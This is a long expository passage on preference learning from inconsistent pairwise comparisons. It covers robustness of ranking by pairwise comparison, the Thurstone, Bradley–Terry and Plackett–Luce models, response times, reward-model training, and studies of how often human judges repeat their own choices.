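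The experiments used 5, 10 or 20 actions, with ten sets of utilities for each number of actions. Every data set had 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. RPC trained one decision tree per pair of actions and counted whole votes. When all the comparisons were correct, Spearman's coefficient averaged .907 for 5 actions, .940 for 10 and .966 for 20.

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier then replaced a growing share of the training comparisons with coin flips but left the test rankings intact, so they could still compare each prediction with the agent's true ranking. A coin flip is right half the time, so replacing 80% of the comparisons leaves 20% + 40% = 60% of them correct.

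The predictions got worse only slowly at first. Even with 80% of the comparisons replaced, so that each one was right with probability 0.6, the coefficient stayed visibly above 0.8. At that level about 24% of triples in the training data are cycles, so the answers would look hardly more consistent than random ones, but RPC could still recover most of the order from them.

Replacing comparisons with coin flips did somewhat more harm than deleting the same number. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier suggest that this is because a classifier that already works well would probably have predicted a correct answer anyway, so it learns little from one more, while a wrong answer can change it a lot. With decision trees, one wrong answer can produce a completely different tree. They conclude that dropping a comparison is better than keeping it if it is no more reliable than a coin flip. If all the comparisons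 are equally unreliable but right more than half the time, keeping them all is better than discarding them all. The experiment doesn't show how to pick out individual bad answers, because every answer was equally uncertain.

The errors average out at two stages. Each decision tree learns from up to 1,000 answers about its own pair, with the wrong answers scattered among right ones from similar cases. The vote then combines many trees, so a mistake by one of them has a limited effect on the ranking. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier conjecture that RPC is particularly robust because a wrong comparison affects only one classifier. In a separate simulation, they gave every classifier the same error rate, and the predicted rankings tended to improve as the number of labels grew. Without noise, the rankings as a whole also became more accurate between 5 and 20 actions, although the share of cases with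 the wrong action in first place rose from 13.4% to 24.0%.

The experiment is good evidence that RPC tolerates this kind of error, but the coin flips were unusually easy to deal with. They were independent, equally common for every pair and unrelated to the case, and there was always an exact underlying order. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier introduced them to imitate the sort of inconsistency they call "quite common" in human judgements, but no person made any of the comparisons, either in this experiment or in the 2008 ones, where the comparisons came from yeast genes and a simple classifier.

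### Why unreliable answers can be enough

The argument that a program can learn a good ranking from unreliable answers has four premises:

- A true order exists.
- Each answer is right more often than not.
- The errors are independent of each other.
- The errors are unrelated to the features that the program generalises from.

If all four assumptions hold, the judge's errors are random, meaning they are independent between judgements and average out as judgements accumulate. Systematic errors don't average out, because they push judgements in the same direction.

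In the simplest case, there are only two wines, and the majority of answers decides which is better. The Marquis de Condorcet studied such majority decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his result as the first and simplest of a family of theorems about how the quality of a group's decisions depends on its size. His theorem assumes that the voters are competent and independent, which correspond to the second and third premises above.

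The table shows how often the majority is right in three situations. In the last column, each answer is right with probability 0.7 on two evenings out of three and 0.4 on the other, and all the answers come from the same evening.

| Number of answers | Each right with probability 0.6 | Each right with probability 0.4 | Right with probability 0.6 on average, all from one evening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
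| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 67% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 67% |

With 101 independent answers that are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias lowers that probability to 0.4, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more answers makes a wrong majority even more likely.

**A true order exists.** This premise can fail even if the judge answers carefully. Hüllermeier and Słowiński contrast preference learning with multiple criteria decision aiding, a field that helps people choose between options that differ in several respects. Its practitioners assume that people construct their preferences while working through a decision, rather than already having them. Hüllermeier and Słowiński also point out that tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on the forecast, but there may be no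 such independent fact about which therapy a program ought to prescribe. If the judge has no preference between two wines until someone asks her, there is no true order for the majority of her answers to match.

A program can still learn from comparisons if no true order lies behind them. Standard analyses assume that true scores exist, but real data may violate this, so *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the comparisons themselves. However the comparisons came about, each possible answer to each pair has some probability, which a program can estimate and use to predict future answers. The premise that a true order exists is needed only for the further claim that the more frequent answer is the correct one.

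**Each answer is right more often than not.** Any probability above one half is enough in principle, but the number of answers needed grows quickly as the probability approaches one half. The majority is right 98% of the time with about 101 answers if each is right with probability 0.6, about 420 at 0.55 and about 10,500 at 0.51. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) also notes that learning becomes very challenging when error rates can be arbitrarily close to one half. It describes the kind of noise in the coin-flip experiment, where errors are independent and occur at one fixed rate, as the easiest.

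Whether the error rate is the same for every pair also matters for RPC. If the judge gets every pair wrong with the same probability e, each preference probability p becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. With m labels, a Borda score S becomes (m − 1)e + (1 − 2e)S. This brings the scores closer together but leaves their order unchanged. With e = 0.4, Borda scores of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8 become 1.06, 0.98 and 0.96. The differences shrink to a fifth of their size, so the program needs at least 25 times as many answers to detect them equally well.

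If the error rates differ between pairs, the order can change. Suppose the true ranking is Malbec ≻ Chardonnay ≻ Sauvignon. The judge is right with probability 0.55 when she compares the Malbec with either of the others, and 0.95 when she compares the Chardonnay with the Sauvignon. She is right more often than not about every pair, but the Borda scores are 1.1 for the Malbec, 1.4 for the Chardonnay and 0.5 for the Sauvignon, so RPC puts the Chardonnay first. Counting whole votes gives the correct ranking here. Borda scores also give the correct ranking if wines further apart in the true order are never harder to compare than wines closer together. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the Malbec and the Sauvignon are harder to tell apart than the Chardonnay and the Sauvignon.

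**The errors are independent.** The last column of the table describes a tasting where every guest would prefer the Malbec if both wines were served properly. On two evenings out of three, the temperature is right and each guest chooses the Malbec with probability 0.7. On the other evenings, the Malbec is too cold and the probability is 0.4. A randomly chosen guest is right 60% of the time, as in the first column, but a majority of 101 guests from one evening is right only about 67% of the time, because most of them make the same mistake when the wine is too cold. If the organisers instead asked one guest on each of 101 unrelated evenings, the errors would be independent and the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

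Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the premises of independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In the tasting, for example, the guests' errors are independent if we consider each evening separately, but on cold evenings the guests are right less than half the time. If we consider all the evenings together, each guest is right more than half the time, but their errors are no longer independent.

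The same problem arises when one judge supplies all the training data, because her habits affect all her answers. Hüllermeier and Słowiński mention the subjective bias of a human teacher as one way training data can violate the usual assumptions. They also mention decisions that depend on each other, such as when an employer can't give one candidate two jobs at once.

A judge's habit can also affect many classifiers at once. The conjecture that RPC is robust relies on each wrong comparison affecting only one classifier, which is true of a single slip. But suppose the Malbec's heavy bottle impresses the judge and raises its probability of winning by 0.2 against each of the three other wines. These errors don't cancel out in the vote, but add 0.6 to the Malbec's Borda score and take 0.2 from each rival's.

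**The errors are unrelated to the features.** A program like RPC rarely sees many answers to the same comparison in the same case, so it generalises from similar cases. The answers must therefore be right more often than not among the cases it treats as similar. Suppose the judge always prefers the taste of the Malbec to the taste of the Chardonnay. At lunch she tastes the wines blind and gives the right answer 90% of the time. At dinner she sees the labels, the Chardonnay's famous name impresses her, and she is right only 30% of the time. If half of her answers come from each meal, she is right 60% of the time overall, the same rate as in the coin-flip experiment with 80% of the comparisons replaced.

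But a classifier that has the time of day as a feature will learn that the judge prefers the Malbec at lunch and the Chardonnay at dinner, and more data will only reinforce this error. Without that feature, it would correctly predict the Malbec at both meals, because she chose the Malbec in 60% of the comparisons overall. Giving a classifier more information about each case can therefore make it better at learning the judge's mistakes.

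The errors can still depend on the features to some extent. *Linear Label Ranking with Bounded Noise* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2022) proved that a program can learn the true ranking even if the error rate varies from case to case, as long as it stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half. Like RPC, the method trains a classifier for each pair of labels, but it uses classifiers designed for this kind of error. It then looks for a ranking that contradicts few of them. The proof assumes that weighted sums of the features determine the true ranking and that the features follow a normal distribution.

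The amount of data the proof requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)⁶, where η is the highest error rate allowed. Raising η from 10% to 40% multiplies the requirement by 4,096, although a program may need much less data in practice. Fotakis and colleagues also say that the standard ways of splitting label ranking into pairs can't tolerate noise, though they acknowledge that random forests seem robust to it in experiments. Their claim is compatible with the 2003 results, which came from an experiment with the easiest kind of noise and offered no general guarantee. Even the weaker condition in their proof excludes the judge who is impressed by famous names, because she is wrong 70% of the time at dinner.

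### Six meanings of "reliable"

The easiest way to check a judge is to ask her the same question twice, but this can't show whether she is right more often than wrong, because a judge who is always wrong also gives the same answer both times. If she answers independently each time and is right with probability 0.6, she gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If she is right with probability 0.4, the result is also 0.52, even though most of her answers would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

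The word "reliable" can refer to at least six different conditions. A judge can meet any one of them and fail another.

| Condition | What it requires | Someone who meets it but fails another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | The same judge gives the same answer to the same comparison on another occasion. | A judge who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is repeatable but not transitive. |
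| Transitivity | A judge who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. | A judge who gives a proper ranking every evening, but a different one each time, is transitive but not repeatable. |
| Context independence | The answer doesn't depend on the other options or on how someone presents the pair. | A judge who can never order a red and a white, whatever else is on the table, meets this condition but not comparability. |
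| Comparability | The judge can put every pair in order. | A judge who always names a winner, but picks whichever glass came first, meets this condition but not context independence. |
| Agreement | Different judges give the same answer to the same comparison. | Two judges who should say which wine will age better, but both pick the sweeter one, agree without being valid. |
| Validity | The answer reflects the quality that it is meant to measure. | Two customers who report their own tastes accurately, but have different tastes, give valid answers without agreeing. |

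## Scores from comparisons: Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce

Unlike RPC, an older family of models includes a theory of why a judge contradicts herself. In these models, each alternative has a score, and the judge's impression of the alternative varies randomly around that score. She therefore makes many mistakes when two scores are close and few when they are far apart.

### Noisy impressions

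The psychologist Louis Thurstone described such a model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In one of his examples, a person compares samples of handwriting for excellence. Each sample causes a reaction in the person, which Thurstone called the "discriminal process" to leave open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The reaction to a sample varies between occasions, following a normal distribution, and the person prefers whichever sample causes the stronger reaction at the time.

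Suppose that wines a and b make impressions with averages s(a) and s(b) and standard deviations σ(a) and σ(b). If the impressions vary independently, the difference between them also follows a normal distribution, so

p(a≻b) = Φ( (s(a) − s(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If both standard deviations are 1 and a's average is one point higher, the judge prefers a 76% of the time.

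In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that is most common today, which uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one:

p(a≻b) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(b) − s(a))).

In this model, the log-odds of a ≻ b equal the difference between the two scores. If we give each wine a strength v = exp(s), the probability of a ≻ b is v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)), so a wine three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. Agresti (1992) introduces the model with tasters who compare brands of chardonnay in pairs. Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications.

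A program fits the scores by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. If the answers are independent, their likelihood is the product of their separate probabilities. If a judge chose the Malbec over the Chardonnay three times out of four, the likelihood is p³(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the Malbec. This is highest at p = 0.75, so the estimated gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. With more wines, the program adjusts all the scores until each wine's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

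The logistic formula can be derived from different assumptions about how judges compare items. It follows from noisy impressions if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, instead of a normal one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also derive it from a population of judges who are each consistent but have different biases. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) gives further derivations, including one that starts from a measure of how simple a model is. So a good fit doesn't show that any single judge is inconsistent.

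### Larger choices and whole rankings

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the ratio of strengths to choices among more than two options. The judge picks each wine with a probability equal to its share of the total strength of the wines on offer. If the strengths are 9, 3 and 1, she picks the strongest wine 9/13 of the time, or about 69%. Luce's rule implies that the ratio between her chances of picking any two wines doesn't depend on which other wines are on offer, and there are well-known counterexamples to this.

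Robin Plackett applied the same rule to rankings in 1975. In the Plackett–Luce model, the judge picks her favourite, removes it, and repeats this with the rest until none are left. If wines a, b and c have strengths 9, 3 and 1, the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c has probability 9/13 × 3/4 = 52%, and its reverse has probability 1/13 × 3/12 = 2%. For any two wines, the model gives the same preference probability as Bradley–Terry.

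Label ranking can use this model too. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe a method in which each wine's strength is the exponential of a weighted sum of the meal's features. The method learns one set of weights per wine from whole rankings, whereas RPC splits the rankings into pairs.

### How much a score assumes

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a beats c equal the odds that a beats b times the odds that b beats c. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time, each of those pairs has odds of 3 to 1. The odds that a beats c must then be 9 to 1, so a beats c 90% of the time.

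The theorem about RPC and the Spearman distance requires much less, only that each answer comes from some ranking. Then a can lose to c only if a loses to b or b loses to c, so p(a≻c) must be at least p(a≻b) + p(b≻c) − 1. This is the triangle condition, and here it allows any value of p(a≻c) from 50% to 100%. The table extends the example to longer chains, in which each wine beats the next 75% of the time.

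| Steps from first wine to last | Lowest possible if answers come from rankings | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, equal standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |

Suppose one step is the difference in score at which people prefer the higher-scoring item three times in four. Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry make almost the same predictions for items two steps apart. For items four steps apart, Bradley–Terry predicts that people will prefer the lower-scoring item about once in 82 comparisons, while Thurstone's model predicts about once in 290. Only comparisons between very unequal items can therefore show which model is right.

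For ten wines, RPC estimates 45 separate probabilities for each meal, while Bradley–Terry derives all 45 from nine differences between scores. This makes Bradley–Terry efficient if its assumption is right, because the program can predict a comparison nobody has made. The assumption also removes some of the difficulties of combining pairs into a ranking. If the Plackett–Luce model is true, sorting by score minimises both the expected Spearman and Kendall distances, so the choice between them can't change the winner.

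### Strong preferences and careful judges

A more precise judge has less noise in her impressions. We can include this in the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying the gap between the scores by a precision β, so that the log-odds of a ≻ b are β(s(a) − s(b)). A careful judge with β = 2 and a gap of 1 chooses a over b 88% of the time, and so does a careless judge with β = 1 and a gap of 2. However many times we ask them, we can estimate only the product of β and the gap from their choices, not either one separately.

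Sun and colleagues calculate how this affects data about language models, assuming that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. If precision and the standard deviation of quality are both 1, judges order 67% of random pairs correctly. Doubling either one raises this to 78%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two effects are "always coupled", so judges may order many pairs correctly only because the pairs were easy.

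Thurstone had noticed a related problem in 1927. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he imagined three samples, A, B and C, whose impressions become more variable as their quality rises. With standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, people choose B over A 71% of the time when B is 1 point better, and they choose C over B equally often when C is 1.5 points better. Equal percentages therefore imply equal gaps in quality only if impressions of every alternative are equally variable. (The last line of the online text gives the ratio of the two gaps upside down.)

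If a judge always prefers the same item in a pair, her answers put no upper limit on the gap between the two scores. Suppose she prefers a to b in 20 comparisons out of 20. The Bradley–Terry likelihood of these answers is 0.38 if the gap is 3, 0.87 if it is 5 and 0.999 if it is 10. The likelihood keeps rising with the gap, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. More answers help little when the true gap is large, because almost all of them will be the same. At a true gap of 5, each answer gives about one thirty-eighth as much information about the size of the gap as it would if the scores were equal.

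### A zero point from an extra label

Comparisons also can't show whether any of the wines is good. If we add 100 to every score, the differences stay the same, and so do the predictions. A judge who likes none of the wines can give the same answers as one who likes them all.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and two colleagues dealt with this by extending RPC to calibrated label ranking, which adds an artificial label to mark the border between acceptable and unacceptable. If the judge says she would drink the Malbec or the Chardonnay tonight but not the Sauvignon, the program records that the first two beat the artificial label and that the artificial label beats the Sauvignon. It trains one more classifier for each wine and then ranks all the labels together.

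For the evening meal, RPC gave the Chardonnay a Borda score of 1.3, the Malbec 0.9 and the Sauvignon 0.8. If the new classifiers give them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of being acceptable, their totals become 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1, and the artificial label scores 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.3. The program therefore recommends the Chardonnay and the Malbec, but not the Sauvignon.

The zero point comes from an extra question, "would you drink this?", which is about one wine rather than a comparison of two. The answers again depend on the judge's standards, which can drift from day to day.

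### What hesitation adds

A judge usually decides faster when she strongly prefers one option. Psychologists often describe this with a diffusion model, in which evidence builds up while she thinks. On average it moves towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap u between the scores, but with random fluctuations. She answers when the evidence for either option reaches a threshold k, which is higher for a more cautious judge. The probability p that she chooses the better option, and her average decision time, are

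p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ku)) and average time = (k/u)(2p − 1).

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a precision of 2k, so we can learn only the product ku from choices. Dividing 2p − 1 by the average time gives u/k, and we can then calculate u and k from ku and u/k. For example, a cautious judge with k = 2 and u = 0.5 and a hastier one with k = 1 and u = 1 both choose the better option 88% of the time, but the cautious judge takes four times as long on average (3.05 against 0.76 in the model's units).

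Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, found that response times help most when preferences are strong, which is when choices contain the least information. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three data sets of human choices and simulated further answers. A program that used these answers to look for each participant's best option made fewer errors when it also used response times. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved that when scores are weighted sums of features, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the weights, but grows much more slowly if the estimate also uses response times. Their experiments also used simulated times. Both results show how much response times would help if people behaved as the diffusion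 model describes.

*ResponseRank* ranks each judge's comparisons from fastest to slowest and uses the Plackett–Luce model to learn larger score gaps for the faster ones. With simulated response times, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But recorded times from 227 crowdworkers who compared chatbot responses did not help, possibly because they included the time workers spent filling in categories and justifications.

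The same comparisons included two other signs of how strong each preference was. Using the judges' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four judges who saw each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points. However, agreement is an imperfect measure of strength, because judges with strong but opposite tastes also disagree.

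Response times may be more useful in a quiet laboratory. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*) had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at and for how long. They report that models using both response times and attention matched people's preferences better than models using choices alone.

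### How reward models came to use Bradley–Terry

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, used the Bradley–Terry formula and made the modern method well known. People watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots or video games and chose the better one in each pair. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. According to Sun and colleagues, the formula was motivated as a special case of Luce's choice rule.

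Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability from p to 0.05 + 0.9p. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's coin-flip experiment has the same kind of error. The allowance matters most for obvious pairs. At a gap of 10, plain Bradley–Terry gives a wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake in the data strongly favours a smaller gap. With the allowance, the probability is about 1 in 20. Reward models for language models are usually trained without the allowance, by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choices.

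These models also have far fewer comparisons for each item than the original applications did. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot contest that collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, people typically compare each response only once. One response in each pair then has all the wins, so if each response had its own free score, the best estimate of the gap between the two scores would be infinite. A reward model avoids this by calculating scores from features that many responses share, so one comparison affects the scores of similar responses.

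People usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the scores for different prompts also have no common zero point. Sun and colleagues compared responses to different prompts, and the resulting reward models were better. They attribute this to larger differences in quality, which make the pairs easier to judge. But their judges were other reward models, which can score any response, so the result doesn't show whether a person can sensibly say that a poem is better than an unrelated piece of tax advice.

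Bradley–Terry can still produce very good reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight models using only the Bradley–Terry objective, on 26 million pairs that people and language models had checked. One with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model in their comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. They also compared an older model with variants trained using different formulas, and all the variants had lower averages. For these models, better data helped more than a different formula. The benchmarks mainly test whether a model ranks the better response first, so the results are only weak evidence about whether the gaps between its scores are right.

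### When the formula is wrong but the order is right

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that Bradley–Terry is an inaccurate model of human preferences and fits the results of about 200 chess programs poorly. Its rankings can still be correct. A fitted model predicts the same number of wins for each alternative as was observed. If the judge has compared every pair equally often, an alternative with more wins gets a higher score, so Bradley–Terry ranks the alternatives exactly as their Borda scores do. Whatever the exact curve, that order is correct, given enough answers, if the judge is right more often than not and alternatives further apart are never harder to compare.

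The order of the scores can depend on how often the judge compares each pair. Suppose she prefers a to b 60% of the time, a to c 90% and b to c 95%. No set of Bradley–Terry scores produces these figures. If she compares each pair 100 times, we expect a to win 60 + 90 = 150 comparisons and b to win 40 + 95 = 135, so the model puts a first. If she compares a with b only 10 times, and the other pairs 100 times each, we expect 96 wins for a and 99 for b, so the model puts b first, although her preferences are the same.

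*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a score that doesn't have this problem. It chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds for every pair, with all pairs weighted equally. In the example, the scores are 0.87 for a, 0.85 for b and −1.71 for c, however often the judge made each comparison. The method needs a good estimate of the log-odds for every pair, including pairs that the judge rarely compared.

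Another solution is to learn the curve from the data, as Yamasaki (2026) does in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*. Yamasaki found that this could improve both predictions and rankings in tests on synthetic data and on football, baseball and tennis results. But no curve can represent a true cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns that fitting scores to cyclic data distorts the ranking, most severely when the data contain only wins and losses.

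A Bradley–Terry model may not give the best ranking, even when the answers follow its formula exactly. Sun and colleagues generated such answers, with between 5% and 38% of them wrong. They compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers that ignored the pairing and learned only which kinds of response tend to win. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the answers were wrong, and the classifiers did better at higher error rates. Sun and colleagues argue that choosing the best of several responses requires only the right order, which is easier to learn than accurate probabilities.

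The order itself can be wrong if the noise is lopsided. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with programs that attempt a task with ten subgoals. One completes 80% or 90% of them with equal probability, so it averages 85%. Another completes all of them 70% of the time and otherwise none, so it averages 70% but wins 70% of their direct comparisons. Bradley–Terry ranks the second program higher, and more data only make that ranking more certain. RPC's vote would do the same if every pair were compared equally often. This order is wrong for someone who wants the highest average, though it suits someone who wants to win as often as possible.

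*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) points out that we can't infer preferences from people's noisy choices without assuming something about the distribution of the noise. The paper proves that response times can replace that assumption if they meet a simple condition, which holds in standard models from economics and psychology.

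## Repeatability: the same question asked twice

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model explain why a judge might contradict herself, but finding out how often she does requires an experiment. Researchers measure repeatability by giving one judge the same comparison on two occasions. This differs from measuring agreement, which requires at least two judges, or validity, which requires independent evidence of which answer is right.

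Some answers match by chance. If the judge gives her more usual answer about a pair with probability q, whatever she said last time, two of her answers match with probability

r = q² + (1 − q)².

A judge with q = 0.9 repeats herself 82% of the time, and one who flips a coin repeats herself 50% of the time. A judge who remembers her first answer and sticks to it will repeat herself more often than the formula implies.

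### Repeated choices between gambles

For more than 70 years, researchers have found that people often choose differently when they face the same decision again. Many of the experiments use gambles, because researchers can describe them exactly and pay out the winnings, which gives people a reason to choose carefully.

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people 100 questions about pairs of gambles, then asked the same 100 again on a second occasion. They used the answers to compare expected utility theory, in which people choose the gamble with the highest average utility, with several more general theories. A theory that gives each person a fixed order for each pair can explain a changed answer only as an error or as a tie between the two gambles.

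In an experiment published in 2001, Hey repeated a set of choices between gambles five times, and people made the same choice in 89.8% of cases from one round to the next. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) used gambles based on Hey's. Each gamble had outcomes between −£1 and £5, with the probabilities written as fractions. People worked through 50 pairs four times in one session, and at the end the computer played out one of their chosen gambles for real money.

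In three of the pairs, one gamble was clearly better. Spicer and colleagues used these to exclude 11 people who seemed not to be paying attention, which left 155. On the other 47 pairs, people made the same choice from one round to another 80.7% of the time. Even attentive people with money at stake therefore changed about one answer in five within a single session.

The experiment also tested whether these reversals came from the order of the questions, since a gamble may look better after a run of bad ones. Half of the rounds used one order and half used another, but people were no more consistent between rounds with the same order than between rounds with different orders. They were more consistent when one gamble's average payout was much higher than the other's, as the score models predict, and less consistent when more rounds separated the two choices.

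People also became more consistent as the session went on, mainly after the first round, although nobody told them how their gambles had turned out. They increasingly followed simple rules, but their choices came no closer to maximising either average winnings or expected utility. A judge who always avoided a possible loss, for example, would repeat her choices perfectly even if the rule greatly reduced her winnings. Repeatability therefore rose without a gain in validity, if we judge the choices by the money they earn.

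### Repeated comparisons of chatbot responses

Developers of reward models rarely ask the same person the same question twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about the user. Participants could rate either response as much better or slightly better than the other, or rate the two as about the same.

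Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their preference in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when their first judgment had been "much better" and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when it had been "slightly better".

The sample is very small. If all 75 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%, but it should be wider because the answers came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance, although it fits the pattern in the gamble experiments. In some of the 24 mismatches, the person may have said "about the same" the second time, which is a milder change than choosing the other response.

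Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers used only 291 clear preferences to build and test their reward model. It predicted 72.8% of them correctly. This sounds mediocre, but the judge's own repeat rate limits how accurate any model can be. The best possible model would always predict her usual answer. If q is the same for every pair, then

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2,

so a repeat rate of 73.9% gives a maximum accuracy of 84.6%. If she is instead certain about some pairs and flips a coin for the rest, the maximum is only 73.9%, the repeat rate itself. If we ignore the middle option, the limit therefore lies somewhere between 74% and 85%, and the model may already have been close to it.

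### Repeated ratings

The best-known figures on inconsistent human feedback come from ratings, not comparisons. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the data behind reward models often don't reflect genuine preferences. They looked at two data sets in which the same person had rated very similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both use a scale of about 100 points.

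They called two ratings inconsistent if the same person scored similar items at least 15 points apart. They measured similarity with a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and they required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which contains no exact repeats.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of similar items rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
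| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median judge's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Not all of these pairs are contradictions. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from 100 people's ratings of only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differed in ways that should affect the score. In one of the four, for example, one prompt asked how a school records its pupils' grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about them. By the researchers' own classification, the person correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs.

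The other three pairs of prompts are a better test because the two prompts in each pair make the same request in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and only 44 had the same prompt, response and model. In a wider search, scores differed by 15 points or more in about 55% of 43,933 pairs. This rate hardly changed when the prompts had to be identical, perhaps because people had scored several different responses to the same prompt. It isn't inconsistent to give those responses different scores.

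The 44 exact repeats are real reversals of a kind, but they can't tell us how common reversals are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion, as with the greeting.
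- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, where the person formed an opinion on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
- They put 4 down to confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- They classed 1 as a genuine but unsettled opinion.

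This sorting relied on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They found that every inconsistency about greetings and similar small talk was a non-attitude, but that follows largely from how they defined the category.

They claim that excluding the most inconsistent judges changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this they measured inconsistency differently. For each judge and type of harm, they divided the variance of the judge's scores by the variance expected for the same number of that judge's ratings chosen at random. A judge who scores every prompt about burglary at 90 therefore counts as very consistent, while one who gives 90 to a request for burglary instructions and 10 to a question about choosing a lock counts as inconsistent, even though that judge might give exactly the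 same scores if asked again.

They then simulated verdicts by groups of five judges. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the judges took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so these are about 11% and 7% of the total, and the 18.6% seems to be their sum. The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. These results show that the choice of judges affects the verdicts, but not that the excluded judges contradicted themselves.

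These are also all changes in ratings, and ratings can change without changing any comparison. If a person scores one response at 87 and later at 54, but would have scored a rival response at 30 both times, they would prefer the first response each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless workers don't explain all the inconsistency, because it remains among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. They also found that age, education, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of it, so developers can't fix the problem by screening out certain kinds of people. The researchers argue that the errors won't all average out either, because some are systematic and depend on the wording.

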